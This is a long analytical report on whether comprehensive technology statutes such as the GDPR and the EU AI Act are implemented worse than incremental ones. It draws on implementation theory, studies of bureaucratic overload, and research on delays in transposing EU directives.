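# Are comprehensive technology laws implemented worse than incremental ones?

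## Comprehensive and incremental statutes, and how to compare their implementation

Legislators can regulate a technology with one comprehensive statute that covers most of its uses, or with a series of incremental ones, each for a single industry, practice or kind of data. The European Union chose comprehensive statutes for personal data, with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and for artificial intelligence, with the AI Act of 2024. The United States has mostly passed incremental ones, and its federal privacy law is split among separate statutes for health care, banking, education, credit reports and video rentals. A common suspicion is that comprehensive statutes go wrong after enactment because agencies write the rules late, funding never arrives, and governments postpone or rewrite the difficult parts before any company has had to obey them.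 Implementation means everything between a statute's enactment and its working in practice, so comparing it involves asking whether these problems happen more often to comprehensive statutes than to incremental ones, and whether breadth is the reason.

Legislators now face this choice over AI. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 AI laws that US states had enacted that year by 1 July, many of them on single subjects such as companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI or automated pricing. It also reported a "near total collapse" of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination over the same months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) had already described a turn from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that comprehensive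 AI bills in Congress have repeatedly run into political obstacles. It described a draft, circulated in June 2026, that dealt mainly with the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and left out most companies that merely use AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-model statutes, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

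There is also pressure in the other direction. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal AI framework must be a single statute that overrides state law, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reported an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members, though their bills would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. Anyone drafting such a bill must decide how much it should cover.

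### What "comprehensive" runs together

*Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) gives the usual legal definitions. An omnibus law sets standards for a large field, which in many countries covers the entire public and private sectors. A sectoral law governs one context of information use, such as video rentals under the US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Similarly, a comprehensive (or omnibus) statute sets many duties across many sectors or uses. An incremental (or narrow) statute covers one sector, practice or kind of data, or makes a limited amendment to an existing law.

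The definition of a comprehensive statute combines the number of sectors covered with the number of duties imposed, and the two can vary separately. A statute may cover every industry and require very little of each, or cover one industry and contain dozens of mandates, a mandate being a single thing that the statute orders an agency, government or company to do. Statutes also differ in how much others must do after the vote. Some work more or less as written, while others have no effect until an agency writes rules, a standards body agrees technical standards, or a government sets up and staffs a new authority. A claim that "comprehensive laws are badly implemented" could be about any of these quantities, and the remedy would accordingly be fewer sectors, fewer duties, or more detail in the statute itself.

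Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, distinguishes a privacy law's scope from its substance. The scope is the data, actors and actions the law governs, and the substance is the rules, obligations, rights and procedures that apply to them. Ohm thinks scholars often attack a law's scope when they dislike its substance. For example, he reads Daniel Solove's case against laws that give special protection to sensitive data mainly as a complaint about how heavy the GDPR's duties for such data are. It is easy to make the same mistake about the GDPR as a whole. A column in Communications of the ACM describes it as "broader, stronger, and deeper" than the European law before it, meaning that it covers more activity, has stronger enforcement and contains more protections. Only "broader" concerns scope. If a data protection authority falls behind on its work under the GDPR, the cause may be the extra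 duties rather than the extra coverage. A law can also be broad without imposing all of the GDPR's duties. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which the column compares with the GDPR, also applies across sectors but requires no data protection officer or records of processing.

Ohm does link a law's scope to the amount of work it leaves for others. When a legislature regulates all "personal information", it does not specify what the law means for a hospital or an advertiser. Agencies must fill in the detail, and they tend to leave much of it to companies. A legislature writing a law on one use of data has to be specific. This tendency is plausible, but not every statute follows it. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 were narrow, yet they set at least 44 deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency, according to a 1986 court ruling cited by Mastrodimos (2023).

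The narrow route would sometimes need more later acts than the broad one. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required each member state to pass national law within three years (transposition). In theory, states could do this through a set of sectoral laws. All of them chose omnibus statutes, and Schwartz thinks that covering the same ground sector by sector in that time would have been extraordinarily difficult. Even with omnibus statutes, only four states met the deadline.

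### Hard cases

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers only health care, but its privacy protections rest on a detailed federal rule. It is therefore narrow in scope and relies heavily on action taken after enactment. It still counts as an incremental statute, and it is useful for the comparison because any problems in implementing it cannot result from covering many sectors.

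A comprehensive law that takes effect in stages is still comprehensive, because the legislature commits itself to every duty in one vote, so each stage has a deadline that can be missed. The AI Act, for example, had a two-year timetable from August 2024, with most of its provisions due on 2 August 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). By May 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported, EU politicians had agreed to modify some of those provisions. If a legislature intends to pass five narrow laws and stops after two, it has missed no deadline, and studies of implementation will not record the other three.

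Colorado's law is harder to classify. The state's 2024 act imposed duties on those who develop or use high-risk AI systems, which are systems the law regulates strictly because of what they are used for, such as hiring or credit. In 2026 legislators replaced it with a bill that AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* describes as a transparency framework that takes effect in 2027. Brennen says the new bill significantly cut the old law's scope. In Ohm's terms, though, much of the cut was to substance, because the duties are lighter but still apply across sectors. The replacement is therefore a comprehensive statute with fewer demands, and it would be a mistake to classify it as incremental because people call it narrower.

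Sources can classify the original act differently. Ohm lists it among his focused laws because it governs one kind of use. The tracker behind Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) sorts by coverage and uses "omnibus" only for laws "affecting every sector", so it would presumably class the act as comprehensive. The choice matters because the act ran into trouble, and an analyst who picks the label after seeing the outcome can make the record of either kind of law look worse. This report treats the act as comprehensive because it reached many uses in many sectors.

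### From enactment to compliance

Several steps lie between the final vote and a change in how anyone behaves, and a statute can stall at each of them.

Implementation starts with funding, at least in principle. A legislature usually has an official estimate of what a bill will cost the government (in US states, a fiscal note), but the estimate does not provide the money. A legislature can impose a duty without funding it, which is called an unfunded mandate. Next, a body has to be put in charge. The statute may name an existing agency or tell governments to choose one, as EU laws do when they require each member state to name a competent authority. That body, or another, then writes the detail. In the United States, agencies do this through rulemaking, the process of writing binding rules under a statute. In EU product law, much of the detail comes instead from European technical standards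 called harmonised standards. If a company follows them, its product is presumed to meet the law.

The next stage is the date of application, when the duties become binding, which may be years after enactment. Enforcement follows through inspections, investigations, fines and lawsuits, and the companies or agencies concerned may then comply.

New York City's Local Law 144, a narrow statute on software that scores or ranks job applicants, went through most of these steps within two years. Only one agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had to run it, but it still started late. After the city enacted the law in late 2021, the department held two rounds of rulemaking and public comment, postponed the start twice, issued final rules in April 2023 and began to apply them that July, as *Null Compliance* (2024) recounts.

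Hartlapp and Falkner (2008), in *Problems of Operationalisation and Data in EU Compliance Research*, complain that researchers often study only the first of these steps, passing the national law, and report the result as a finding about "implementation" or "compliance". A country can pass a perfect national law on time and never send an inspector to enforce it. Hartlapp and Falkner count a country as compliant only if it meets its obligations at every stage of the process.

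### Six measures and what each can hide

The most familiar measure is **days late**, the time between a statutory deadline, by which an agency or government must act, and the day it acted. A statute without deadlines can never be late on this measure, however long implementation takes. The result also depends on what counts as finishing. Hartlapp and Falkner studied six EU directives on social policy, which member states must carry out through national law, in each of fifteen member states, for a total of ninety cases. The average delay was 18.5 months when measured to the date governments notified the European Commission of their national laws, and 34.8 months when measured to the date those laws were essentially correct, with only minor details missing or wrong.

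The error varied by country. Summed over the six directives, the two ways of counting differed by 82.5 months for Great Britain and by 238 for Germany, so notification dates can change how countries rank as well as make all of them look better. One government had notified a draft that it never adopted. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) treats a rule that an agency never issues as the extreme form of a missed deadline, but such a rule has no completion date, so an average over finished rules leaves it out.

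The **share of mandates completed** does capture rules that were never issued, but it gives a report to a committee the same weight as the rule on which the whole statute depends, and it reveals little about how well each mandate was carried out. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked transparency requirements at up to 220 US federal agencies. Nearly half had published no inventory of their uses of AI, including agencies that demonstrably used machine learning, and those that did publish were inconsistent. In a related white paper, Lawrence and colleagues warned that "checking these boxes is not the end itself".

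The share of missed deadlines also depends on which mandates are counted. R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* cites a 2012 tally by the American Action Forum in which agencies had missed 47% of the deadlines associated with the Affordable Care Act, the comprehensive US health insurance statute of 2010. It also cites a tally by Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group, of 159 regulations with statutory deadlines in 2011, under the Affordable Care Act and other statutes, of which agencies had failed to finish 78% on time. The lower figure for the Affordable Care Act is not evidence that agencies met its deadlines more often than federal deadlines in general, because the first tally covers a single act and the second a single year.

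Budget and staffing figures are sometimes hard evidence of how well a law is being implemented. Ohm, for example, cites a count of only 40 to 45 employees in the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. But agencies often absorb new duties into existing budgets, so the lack of a budget line for a new law does not prove that nobody is working on it. Even a large sum can be inadequate if the statute has a hundred mandates. Comparisons of total funding will tend to favour comprehensive statutes, though comparisons of funding per mandate may not. Neither figure is very useful without an estimate of what the work needs.

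**Enforcement.** Few fines may mean that companies obey the law or that nobody is checking. *Null Compliance* (2024) reported no known complaints under New York City's hiring law, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the city department that enforces the law relies on complaints and cannot investigate on its own initiative. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the department and called its enforcement "ineffective", citing faulty complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

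European infringement figures have a similar defect. Hartlapp and Falkner call the cases that the Commission pursues against member states the "tip of the iceberg", and they add that the Commission may well treat notorious latecomers more strictly, so these cases may not be representative of the rest. The timing of a study can also mislead. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a narrow statute on fingerprints and faceprints, was little used for years, and a study of its first five years would have concluded that it had no practical effect. Lawsuits against technology companies became routine after the state's supreme court clarified how freely people could sue under it.

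**Compliance.** This measure matters most and is the hardest to take. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites and job postings of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that New York City's law requires of those who use automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3%. The number of employers that broke the law is unknown, because the duties apply only when the software's output counts for more than any other factor in a decision, overrules other evidence, or stands alone. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have judged its tool out of scope, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have an audit but not publish it for fear of lawsuits. The study uses the term "null compliance"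 for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Broad statutes that let companies judge their own risk will make violations just as hard to count, perhaps harder.

**Survival.** Whether a statute escapes repeal or replacement is easy to observe and gives some evidence of how well it was implemented. Colorado's 2024 act did not survive. But nobody has a reason to repeal a law that isn't enforced, and an amendment can repair a law as well as severely weaken it. Frontier-model statutes have existed only since 2025, so their survival is not yet evidence of how well they are implemented.

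### One law with 100 mandates against one with a single mandate

A hypothetical example shows the problem with units. Suppose one statute contains 100 mandates, and agencies carry out 50 on time and 50 one year late. A second statute contains one mandate, which the agency carries out five years late.

| What the analyst counts | 100 mandates | One mandate | Which law looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
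| Share of mandates on time | 50% | 0% | 100 mandates |
| Number of mandates missed | 50 | 1 | One mandate |
| Average delay per mandate | 6 months | 5 years | 100 mandates |
| Delay added up over all mandates | 50 years | 5 years | One mandate |
| Delay until everything is done | 1 year | 5 years | 100 mandates |
| Whole statute on time? | No | No | Neither |

All six rows are correct, and advocates on either side can cite one in good faith. Small changes in the data can alter these results. If one of the fifty late mandates took six years instead of one, the average delay would rise only from 6 months to 6.6, but the large statute would become the last to be finished.

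The row for whether the whole statute was on time is the most misleading, because it is biased against large statutes even when size does no harm. If agencies have a 90% chance of meeting each deadline in any statute, and each outcome is independent, a statute with one mandate will be fully on time 90% of the time. A statute with 100 mandates will be fully on time about once in 38,000 times. Even if agencies met 99% of their deadlines, the large statute would be fully on time only 37% of the time. Real delays are not independent, since one hiring freeze can hold up thirty rules. This raises the large statute's chance somewhat but does not remove the bias. Scoring laws as either "fully implemented" or "not" will therefore show comprehensive laws failing more often, even if agencies treat every mandate alike.

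Counting by mandate removes this bias and is the better choice for most comparisons, but it ignores how mandates within a statute depend on one another. If the fifty late mandates include the rule that defines who the law covers, the fifty completed on time may have no effect, even though the law's record is 50% on time. A sensible approach is to count by mandate, then check separately whether the mandates that others depend on were late.

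### Why broad and narrow laws are not alike to begin with

Even with the unit settled, a difference in the figures may come from confounding rather than breadth. Comprehensive and incremental laws start out in different circumstances, some of which cause delay on their own.

The most obvious source of bias in this comparison is opposition. Ohm argues that an omnibus privacy bill affects every company that holds data, so telecoms firms, platforms and manufacturers all lobby on it at once, and the largest platforms treat it as a threat to their existence. A bill on reproductive health data would draw fewer of these companies. Companies that lose the vote can keep opposing the law in the rulemaking, the courts and the next legislative session. The bias could also favor broad statutes. Ohm complains that lobbying waters omnibus bills down before they pass, and a watered-down statute is easier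 to carry out, so the bills that pass would make breadth look better than it is.

*A Race for the Regs*, a study of US public laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to impose rulemaking deadlines under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. The study's explanation is that the majority wants to lock in its policies before it loses power. Congress often passes ambitious statutes under unified government too. If those statutes carry more and tighter deadlines, agencies will miss more of them, even when they work just as fast as they would under a modest statute with no deadline.

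Comprehensive statutes also tend to attract more attention. Think tanks and advocacy groups publish running tallies for a statute like the Affordable Care Act, and a missed deadline makes news, while a late rule under an obscure amendment may go unnoticed for years. Deadlines also invite scrutiny from the courts, because a plaintiff can cite a missed one. Where Congress has set no deadline, judges usually defer to the agency and are reluctant to order it to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. More scrutiny uncovers more failures, but it may also prevent some, since agencies may work faster when they are being watched.

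Researchers' choice of cases can also bias the results. Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012), who reviewed research on compliance with EU directives, warned that its findings risk bias because the cases are not a random sample. Scholars who pick policy fields and countries known for compliance problems are likely to find more problems than a random sample would show. The same bias could affect studies of comprehensive technology laws, because these laws are famous and their best-known failures come to mind first.

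Adjusting for all of this can remove part of the effect of breadth itself, as opposition shows. Some opposition arises because a bill is strict. That part is a confounder, since a narrow bill with equally strict duties would provoke it too, and an analyst should adjust for it. But some arises because a broad bill gives every industry a reason to fight. This is one of the ways breadth harms implementation, so an analyst who adjusts for it will underestimate the harm. Separating the two requires broad laws with light duties, such as Colorado's replacement act, and narrow laws with heavy duties, such as Illinois's statute on biometric data, and there are few of either.

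## Arguments that breadth harms implementation, and arguments that it helps

Breadth could damage a statute after enactment in ways other than provoking opposition. Political scientists have described several, mostly in work on government programmes in general. Few of them were comparing comprehensive statutes with incremental ones, so applying their arguments to breadth requires an extra premise, which is often the weakest.

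### Joint action

The best-known argument comes from a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the Economic Development Administration's disappointing attempt to carry it out. The causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*). Officials needed approvals from many participants and had to maintain agreements after reaching them.

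Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 separate agreements that the project needed. If every agreement must succeed and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.95^70, or about 3%. The chance of success falls below 50% at the fourteenth agreement. Even if each agreement has a 99% chance, the project has only about a 49% chance. A project can therefore fail even when each agreement is very likely, hence the phrase in the book's subtitle, "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All".

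The calculation assumes that nobody gets a second attempt and that no agreement affects any other. Elinor Bowen disputed both assumptions in 1982. Officials who hear "no" usually ask again. If each agreement gets two tries at 95%, it fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chance that all 70 succeed rises from 3% to about 84%. Persistence helps less when the starting odds are worse. At 80% per try, two tries each give the project about a 6% chance. The tries may also not be independent, since a department that refused in March because it had no money will probably refuse again in June.

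Bowen also allowed for agreements that influence one another. An official can combine several approvals into one negotiation, or win over the important participants first so that others follow. If the first ten agreements each have a 95% chance and the other sixty then rise to 99.9% because nobody wants to be the last holdout, the project succeeds about 56% of the time without any retries.

None of these figures describes a real programme. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations. The 84% has the same problem, because nobody measured the 95% it starts from. The model still supports the modest claim that the more agreements a programme needs, the more chances it has to go wrong, other things being equal.

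Retries also take time, so under Bowen's reply much of the failure becomes delay. If each of 70 agreements has a 95% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, an average of 3.5 need a second. If the agreements come one after another and each retry adds three months, the programme runs about ten months late. A programme with seven agreements would run about one month late on average. Measured by delay, a programme with many agreements still looks worse, even if it nearly always succeeds eventually.

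This counts against comprehensive statutes only if they need more agreements than incremental ones. They often do, but Oakland is an awkward example because the project was narrow. One agency was trying to create jobs in one city, and the 70 agreements came from the number of participants. A sweeping statute that lets individuals sue and leaves the rest to the courts might need far fewer.

The model also counts a project as a success only if every part of it works. This all-or-nothing scoring is biased against large statutes, just as it is with deadlines. Suppose a comprehensive statute has ten parts that work separately, and each part needs seven agreements of its own, each with a 95% chance of being reached. The chance that all ten parts work is again about 3%. But each part has about a 70% chance of working, so on average seven of the ten will work, the same as with ten narrow statutes.

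Breadth affects implementation when a law's parts depend on the same agreement. If all ten parts of a comprehensive statute rely on one regulator's definition of "automated decision", failure to agree on that definition stops all ten. Ten narrow statutes with separate definitions would rarely all fail together, though somebody would have to negotiate ten definitions. If every definition has the same odds of being agreed, both approaches get the same number of parts implemented on average, but the results vary more under the comprehensive statute.

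### Limited knowledge

A different argument concerns what legislators can know when they draft a law. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, compares two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. In principle, the administrator could rank every relevant value, outline every possible policy, from strict central price control to a completely free market, and calculate which achieves the most, but this would take an enormous amount of research. The administrator could instead pick a simple goal, such as level prices, compare the few policies that come to mind, and predict their effects from the record of similar small steps. Administrators who work this second way expect to achieve their goals only partially, so they expect to keep repeating the process as conditions change and their predictions improve.

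Lindblom thought the second method was better as well as more common. That view rests on the premises that nobody can foresee the consequences of a large change, that experience is a fair guide to small changes because they differ so little from existing policy, and that someone notices and corrects a small change when it goes wrong. In *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a one-page briefing for city officials, Davis (2013) describes the aim as "skilful incompleteness".

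Lindblom was writing about how people choose policies, so his argument applies to implementation only if drafting mistakes cause the later problems. Some drafting mistakes do cause problems. A definition may not fit the software that companies use, or a legislature may give a duty to an agency that lacks the expertise. A legislature that regulates one use of a technology first can find such mistakes while they affect only one industry. Lindblom's argument offers no remedy for hiring freezes and lawsuits, which have other causes.

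The premise about correction is the most doubtful, because it requires the legislature to return to the subject. Many never do, and small steps can leave gaps for years. The Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* notes that incremental policymaking frustrates citizens, who see it as sluggish and unresponsive. Davis relays the standard reply that a fast series of small changes can overtake a large change that comes rarely, which is true if the series stays fast. A legislature that passes one narrow technology law a year may address more issues in a decade than one that spends the decade failing to pass an omnibus bill, but not if it stops after two.

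Lindblom himself accepted that small steps neglect important outcomes, alternatives and values, but he expected others to defend whatever one policymaker ignored. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he held that every important value or interest has a "watchdog", and that bargaining among them protects society's values better than any attempt at complete analysis. This is more plausible for banks and hospitals than for rejected job applicants, who may not know that software screened them out and have no association to lobby for them.

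A narrow law can also be hard to undo. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) argue in the conclusion of *Triage Bureaucracy* that a rule creates stakeholders with an interest in keeping it, so abolishing rules is politically harder than adopting them. If they are right, legislators correct a narrow law mostly by adding another one. When ten narrow laws copy the same faulty definition, which is fairly common when drafters work from a model bill, the legislature has to pass ten amendments instead of one.

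A comprehensive statute can still allow learning by small steps. The legislature can enact a general duty and let an agency write the rules one industry at a time, revising them as it learns. Lindblom's argument favours detail that is easy to change, and a narrow statute with every threshold written into it may be harder to correct than a broad one that leaves the thresholds to rulemaking.

### Workload

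Even a well-drafted law takes effort to carry out, and longer and more intricate laws take more. Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner (2024), in *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, divide this burden into three kinds. Longer, more detailed laws take more work to turn into national law and apply, and they contain more provisions that can be violated. Difficult wording makes the text harder to understand. Cross-references require officials to check each provision against others, inside the same law and outside it.

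The argument also assumes, as Haag and colleagues state, that public administrations cannot usually add staff and money as fast as the law requires. If they could, a more complex law would cost more but would not be implemented any worse. Their study of EU directives found more late transposition where the text was more complex, and some sign that capable administrations cope better.

But a law's complexity, like its number of duties, can vary separately from its breadth. Haag and colleagues built their complexity index from six features of a law's text: the number of elements, how deeply they nest, references within the law, references to other laws, readability, and variety of vocabulary. None of these measures how many sectors the law covers.

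Breadth might still raise the workload because adding provisions creates many more possible conflicts. Ten provisions make 45 possible pairs, while 100 make 4,950. If officials must check every pair for conflicts, a law ten times as long needs more than a hundred times as much checking. Splitting the law into ten laws of ten provisions leaves 450 pairs within the laws and 4,500 between them. No drafter had to check the pairs between laws, and a company covered by all ten must reconcile them itself. Splitting reduces the work only when the narrow laws cover activities that don't overlap, such as hospital records and video rentals, and in that case the sections of a comprehensive law on those subjects wouldn't conflict either.

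### What one large law can create

Supporters of comprehensive statutes also point to the shortage of staff and money, but argue that a large law is more likely to relieve it. A new regulator needs a head, lawyers, technical staff and a system for handling complaints, whether it enforces five duties or fifty. A legislature can justify that expense for a law that covers the whole economy, but will rarely do so for a law on one kind of software. It instead gives the new duty to an existing office, which often already has a full workload.

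A weakness of this argument is that legislatures can create a regulator and then underfund it. England's Environment Agency began as an integrated "one-stop shop" for environmental regulation. *The United Kingdom* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025), another chapter of *Triage Bureaucracy*, describes chronic underfunding, departing staff and a growing workload at the agency, which now neglects or postpones many of its tasks. Britain's specialised Pensions Regulator has largely avoided these problems. This one comparison proves little about the effect of breadth, since the Environment Agency lost budget while it gained duties, but it does show that a broad regulator can end up worse off than a narrow one.

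Supporters also expect a large law to create a constituency of people and companies who will defend it when budgets are tight. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, who has followed major US reforms after enactment, argues that a reform lasts when it changes the surrounding politics and gives people reason to invest in the new arrangement. But his cases do not favour breadth. Airline deregulation, which concerned one industry, lasted, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed tax breaks across the economy, began to unravel as later Congresses added new ones.

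Knill and colleagues' point about stakeholders applies to any rule, broad or narrow. A narrow law may even have more determined defenders, because its benefits go to a small group who know what they would lose. A broad data protection law benefits nearly everyone a little, and its most organised supporters may be the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services.

### Many small laws in the same offices

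The better evidence that breadth helps implementation is indirect. It comes from research on policy accumulation, the term Christoph Knill, Christian Adam, Yves Steinebach and others use for governments adopting policies faster than they abolish them. In the six European countries that Knill and colleagues compare, the average stock of environmental policies grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, and the stock of social policies by 28.3%. The administrative resources for carrying them out stagnated or, in many cases, declined.

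Overloaded agencies triage their work, deciding which tasks to do properly, which to delay and which to drop. In 2021 the Environment Agency told its staff to ignore pollution incidents with little or no impact and concentrate on the serious ones. Officers objected that they could not tell which incidents were serious without attending them. Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, point out that researchers have traditionally studied the success or failure of individual policies, and so have paid little attention to the combined burden of all the policies an agency must implement.

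Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, measured the effect of adding one program to an agency's workload. The US Acid Rain Program, part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to police power plant emissions through limits and tradable allowances. Its first phase began in 1995 and covered the largest polluters, which were in six of the agency's ten regions. The other four regions had no plants to regulate under the program until the second phase in 2000. For five years, only the first six regions had the extra work, although staff numbers in the two groups did not differ significantly.

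The researchers compared the two groups of regions year by year, using 4,338 industrial sites that the EPA had inspected at least once and excluding inspections carried out only for the Acid Rain Program. Before 1995, the trends in the two groups were nearly parallel. By the third year of the programme, a site in the regions with extra work was about 22.6% less likely to be inspected, relative to the other regions. Site visits fell most. Requests for data, which inspectors can review from their desks, rose slightly but did not make up the difference, and state and local inspectors did not step in. The gap between the regions closed around the time the programme reached all of them, as one would expect if every region was by then short of time.

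*Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), the published version of the study, adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, in which officials described the same habit. The EPA result is especially informative because the Acid Rain Program displaced other work even though it was fairly easy to run. Most of its regulations were procedural, and the pollution controls were affordable.

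The harm was to the enforcement of older laws. A researcher who studied only the Acid Rain Program would have missed it, and might have called the programme a model of good implementation. The same could happen with a narrow technology law that an agency enforces well by taking inspectors from other work.

How much this favours comprehensive statutes depends on whether their duties come with new staff. The accumulation studies count policy measures, and one statute can contain dozens. The Acid Rain Program was one part of a large package of amendments. The evidence shows that new duties without new staff crowd out old ones, whether the new duties come from one statute or many.

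The case for breadth also depends on legislatures funding large laws better. Knill and colleagues' explanation of why some agencies avoid triage lends this some support. Agencies do better when politicians cannot easily shift the blame for failure, when the agency has a way to ask for more resources, and when its staff are committed enough to absorb extra work. A famous statute might make blame harder to shift, because voters remember who passed it, but a statute that divides its duties among many bodies gives politicians more people to blame. The remedies Knill and colleagues propose are procedural. Denmark's environmental agency, for example, has a process that makes policymakers assess whether a new regulation is feasible before they enact it, and they could do that for a law of any size.

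### If the mandates are the same

A legislature could pass 100 mandates as one comprehensive statute or as ten narrow ones with ten mandates each, keeping the wording, agencies, funding and deadlines the same. If breadth itself harms implementation, the single statute should still be implemented worse.

Much of the apparent difference between comprehensive and incremental laws may come from how lawmakers package provisions, which is easy to change. Knill and colleagues cite research on US agencies that had to remove old rules whenever they issued new ones. Some responded by putting more provisions into each rule, a practice called "regulatory bundling". This made the number of rules look smaller without lightening the duties they imposed.

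Timing can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agency can complete 20 mandates a year, and every mandate is due one year after enactment. If the legislature passes all 100 in one statute, the agency finishes 20 on time and 80 late, the last of them four years late. If it passes the ten narrow laws six months apart, the agency finishes each within six months and misses no deadlines. Either way, the agency completes the hundredth mandate five years after the first enactment. The narrow laws have a perfect record because the legislature asked for the work later. If it had passed all ten at once, they would have missed as many deadlines as the comprehensive statute.

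The only real difference left in the example is who decides the order of the work. A legislature that spaces out narrow laws sets the priorities itself, but if it passes everything at once, the agency chooses what to do first and may put easy mandates ahead of important ones. Legislators can avoid this by staggering the dates within a comprehensive statute, as the EU did with the AI Act.

Comprehensive and incremental laws would differ in a few other ways even if their provisions were worded identically. A comprehensive statute needs one budget decision where narrow ones need several, so each defeat or victory matters more. When legislators reopen it to repair one clause, lobbyists get a chance to attack the others. It can also use one definition throughout, which saves companies and officials much of the work of comparing definitions, but every provision then depends on that definition.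 Some of these effects favour breadth and others count against it, and theory alone is not enough to determine the net effect.

The disagreement comes down to a handful of factual premises, each of which researchers could check.

| Premise | Which case needs it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad statutes need more agreements for each mandate | Against breadth | Counts of the approvals behind each mandate in broad and narrow statutes |
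| Legislators correct narrow laws sooner | Against breadth | Time between a reported fault and the amendment that fixes it |
| Broad statutes are more complex even with the same number of duties | Against breadth | Text measures for statutes matched by number of mandates |
| Broad statutes bring more money and staff for each mandate, and keep them | For breadth | Budgets and posts per mandate at enactment and five years later |
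| Narrow laws more often burden existing offices without extra staff | For breadth | Staff numbers and enforcement of older duties before and after each new law |

The most direct test would compare places that adopted the same mandates, some in one act and others in several. American states may allow this comparison because they copy one another's bills. Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive does not, because every member state chose an omnibus statute. A study of the American states would have to match them on funding and on who opposed the bills. It would also have to track the agencies' older duties, as Kaplaner and colleagues did, since a new law could look well run only because inspections stopped elsewhere.

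## What studies of EU directives found about complexity and delay

EU directives provide the largest body of evidence close to this question. A directive sets goals that bind every member state, but each state passes its own law to reach them, normally by a common deadline. König and Luetgert (2008), in *Troubles with Transposition*, put the average deadline at two years after adoption. Because fifteen or more governments implement the same directive at the same time, researchers can more easily separate the effect of the law from the effect of the country. Delay probably stems from the directive when most governments are late with it but punctual with another, and from domestic causes when one government is late with nearly every directive.

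Haag and colleagues see another advantage in studying directives. A government that writes its own laws can avoid passing ones it expects to implement badly, or hide the failure afterwards. Directives make both harder because the EU adopts them, national ministries and parliaments implement them, and the European Commission records the implementing laws each state reports. The separation is only partial, since national ministers help negotiate directives.

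### Complexity and delay in 998 directives

Haag and colleagues studied the 998 directives that the EU adopted through its legislative procedures from November 1993 to the end of 2022. They paired each directive with every state that had to transpose it, which gave them up to 20,509 cases.

Each directive's complexity score is the average of six measures of its structure, language and cross-references, all put on a common scale. A directive can therefore score high because it is long, hard to read or heavily cross-referenced.

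They then looked at three outcomes. Notification means that a state told the Commission of at least one new national law carrying out the directive, which happened in 69% of cases. Timeliness is the share of a state's notified measures that met the deadline, and it averaged 23%. Infringement means that the Commission pursued a case over incorrect transposition or bad application as far as a formal request to comply, which happened in about 5% of cases.

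Haag and colleagues found that states notified national measures for complex directives more often than for simple ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that complex directives may be more prominent, which puts more pressure on governments to report something, or that they need several national laws, so a state is more likely to report at least one.

More complex directives did worse on the other two outcomes. When complexity rose by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average directive and one more complex than five in six), the share of national measures on time fell from about 23% to about 20%, and the chance of an infringement case rose by about 2 percentage points. Ten directives of average complexity, each binding 27 states, would lead to about 14 infringement cases, and ten directives one standard deviation more complex would lead to about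 19.

The differences between the most and least complex directives are much larger. Haag and colleagues estimate that the most complex directive in their data had a share of measures on time 21 percentage points lower than the least complex, and a chance of infringement 14 points higher. The infringement figure is rough because they fitted a straight line to a yes-or-no outcome. They note that such models predict probabilities reliably only between about 20% and 80%, and infringement rates are mostly far below that range.

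Over the same 998 directives, the Netherlands averaged 32% of measures on time and Greece 13%, a difference about as large as that between the least and most complex directives. The factors that Haag and colleagues measured, including complexity, explain only 3% to 4% of the variation in each outcome. Much of the rest comes from unmeasured features of particular directives and of particular countries in particular years.

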